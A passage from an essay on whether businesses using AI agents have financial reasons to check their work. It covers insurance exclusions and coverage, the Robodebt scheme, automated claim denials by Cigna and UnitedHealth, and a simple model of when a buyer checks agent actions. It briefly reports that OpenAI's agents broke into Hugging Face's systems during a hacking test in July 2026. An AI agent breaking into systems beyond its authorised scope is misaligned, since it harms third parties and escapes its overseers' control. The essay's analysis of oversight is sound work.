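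Insurance can undo this incentive. With a policy that covers everything above the first $10,000, the shop would bear only 5% of the same loss. But insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for some of these risks. Since January 2026, they have had the option of using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, to exclude harm connected with generative AI from general liability policies. A buyer whose policy has this exclusion has to pay for that harm itself, so it has more reason to check the agent's work.

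Other insurers have chosen to cover the risk. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To price such a policy, an insurer must estimate how often the tool fails, which few buyers can do well on their own. It could then charge less to buyers who require human approval for large payments. The demand for oversight would then come from the insurer, out of the same self-interest that optimists expect to motivate the buyer.

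Like the buyer, though, an insurer loses money only when someone makes a successful claim. If 95% of wronged patients never appeal, neither the company that refused them nor its insurer has a financial reason to find the mistakes.

### Whether accidents tighten control

Public criticism did little to change Australia's Robodebt scheme. It was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial supervisor. The New Daily reports that the scheme was ruled unlawful that year. For almost three years, officials knew about the complaints while other people bore most of the loss.

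Members of Congress also questioned Cigna after the press reports on PxDx. ProPublica describes a letter in which Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers suggested that patients might be paying for care their insurance should cover. Two years later, Cigna was still denying any wrongdoing in court. UnitedHealth stopped using nH Predict for admission requests six months before the lawsuit and gave no reason in its court filing. It continued to use the software to plan reviews of patients already in nursing facilities.

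By contrast, American mortgage lenders documented loans more carefully after the housing crash, when they had to buy back more of the faulty ones.

The agent incidents of summer 2026 put most of the immediate pressure on developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause was a developer's decision about models it was still building, so it doesn't show that the businesses using its agents became more careful. A bank that narrowed its agents' permissions after the break-in, or a hospital that brought back an approval step it had dropped, would be evidence of that.

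An accident elsewhere can still make a buyer more cautious by raising its estimate of *p*, the chance of an error. If the shop bears 10% of the harm and thinks its agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong, it will check only actions that could do more than $25,000 of harm. If it hears of an accident and raises its estimate to one in 100, the threshold falls to $2,500. The shop would still leave the $1,000 wedding order unchecked, because its share of the customer's loss hasn't changed.
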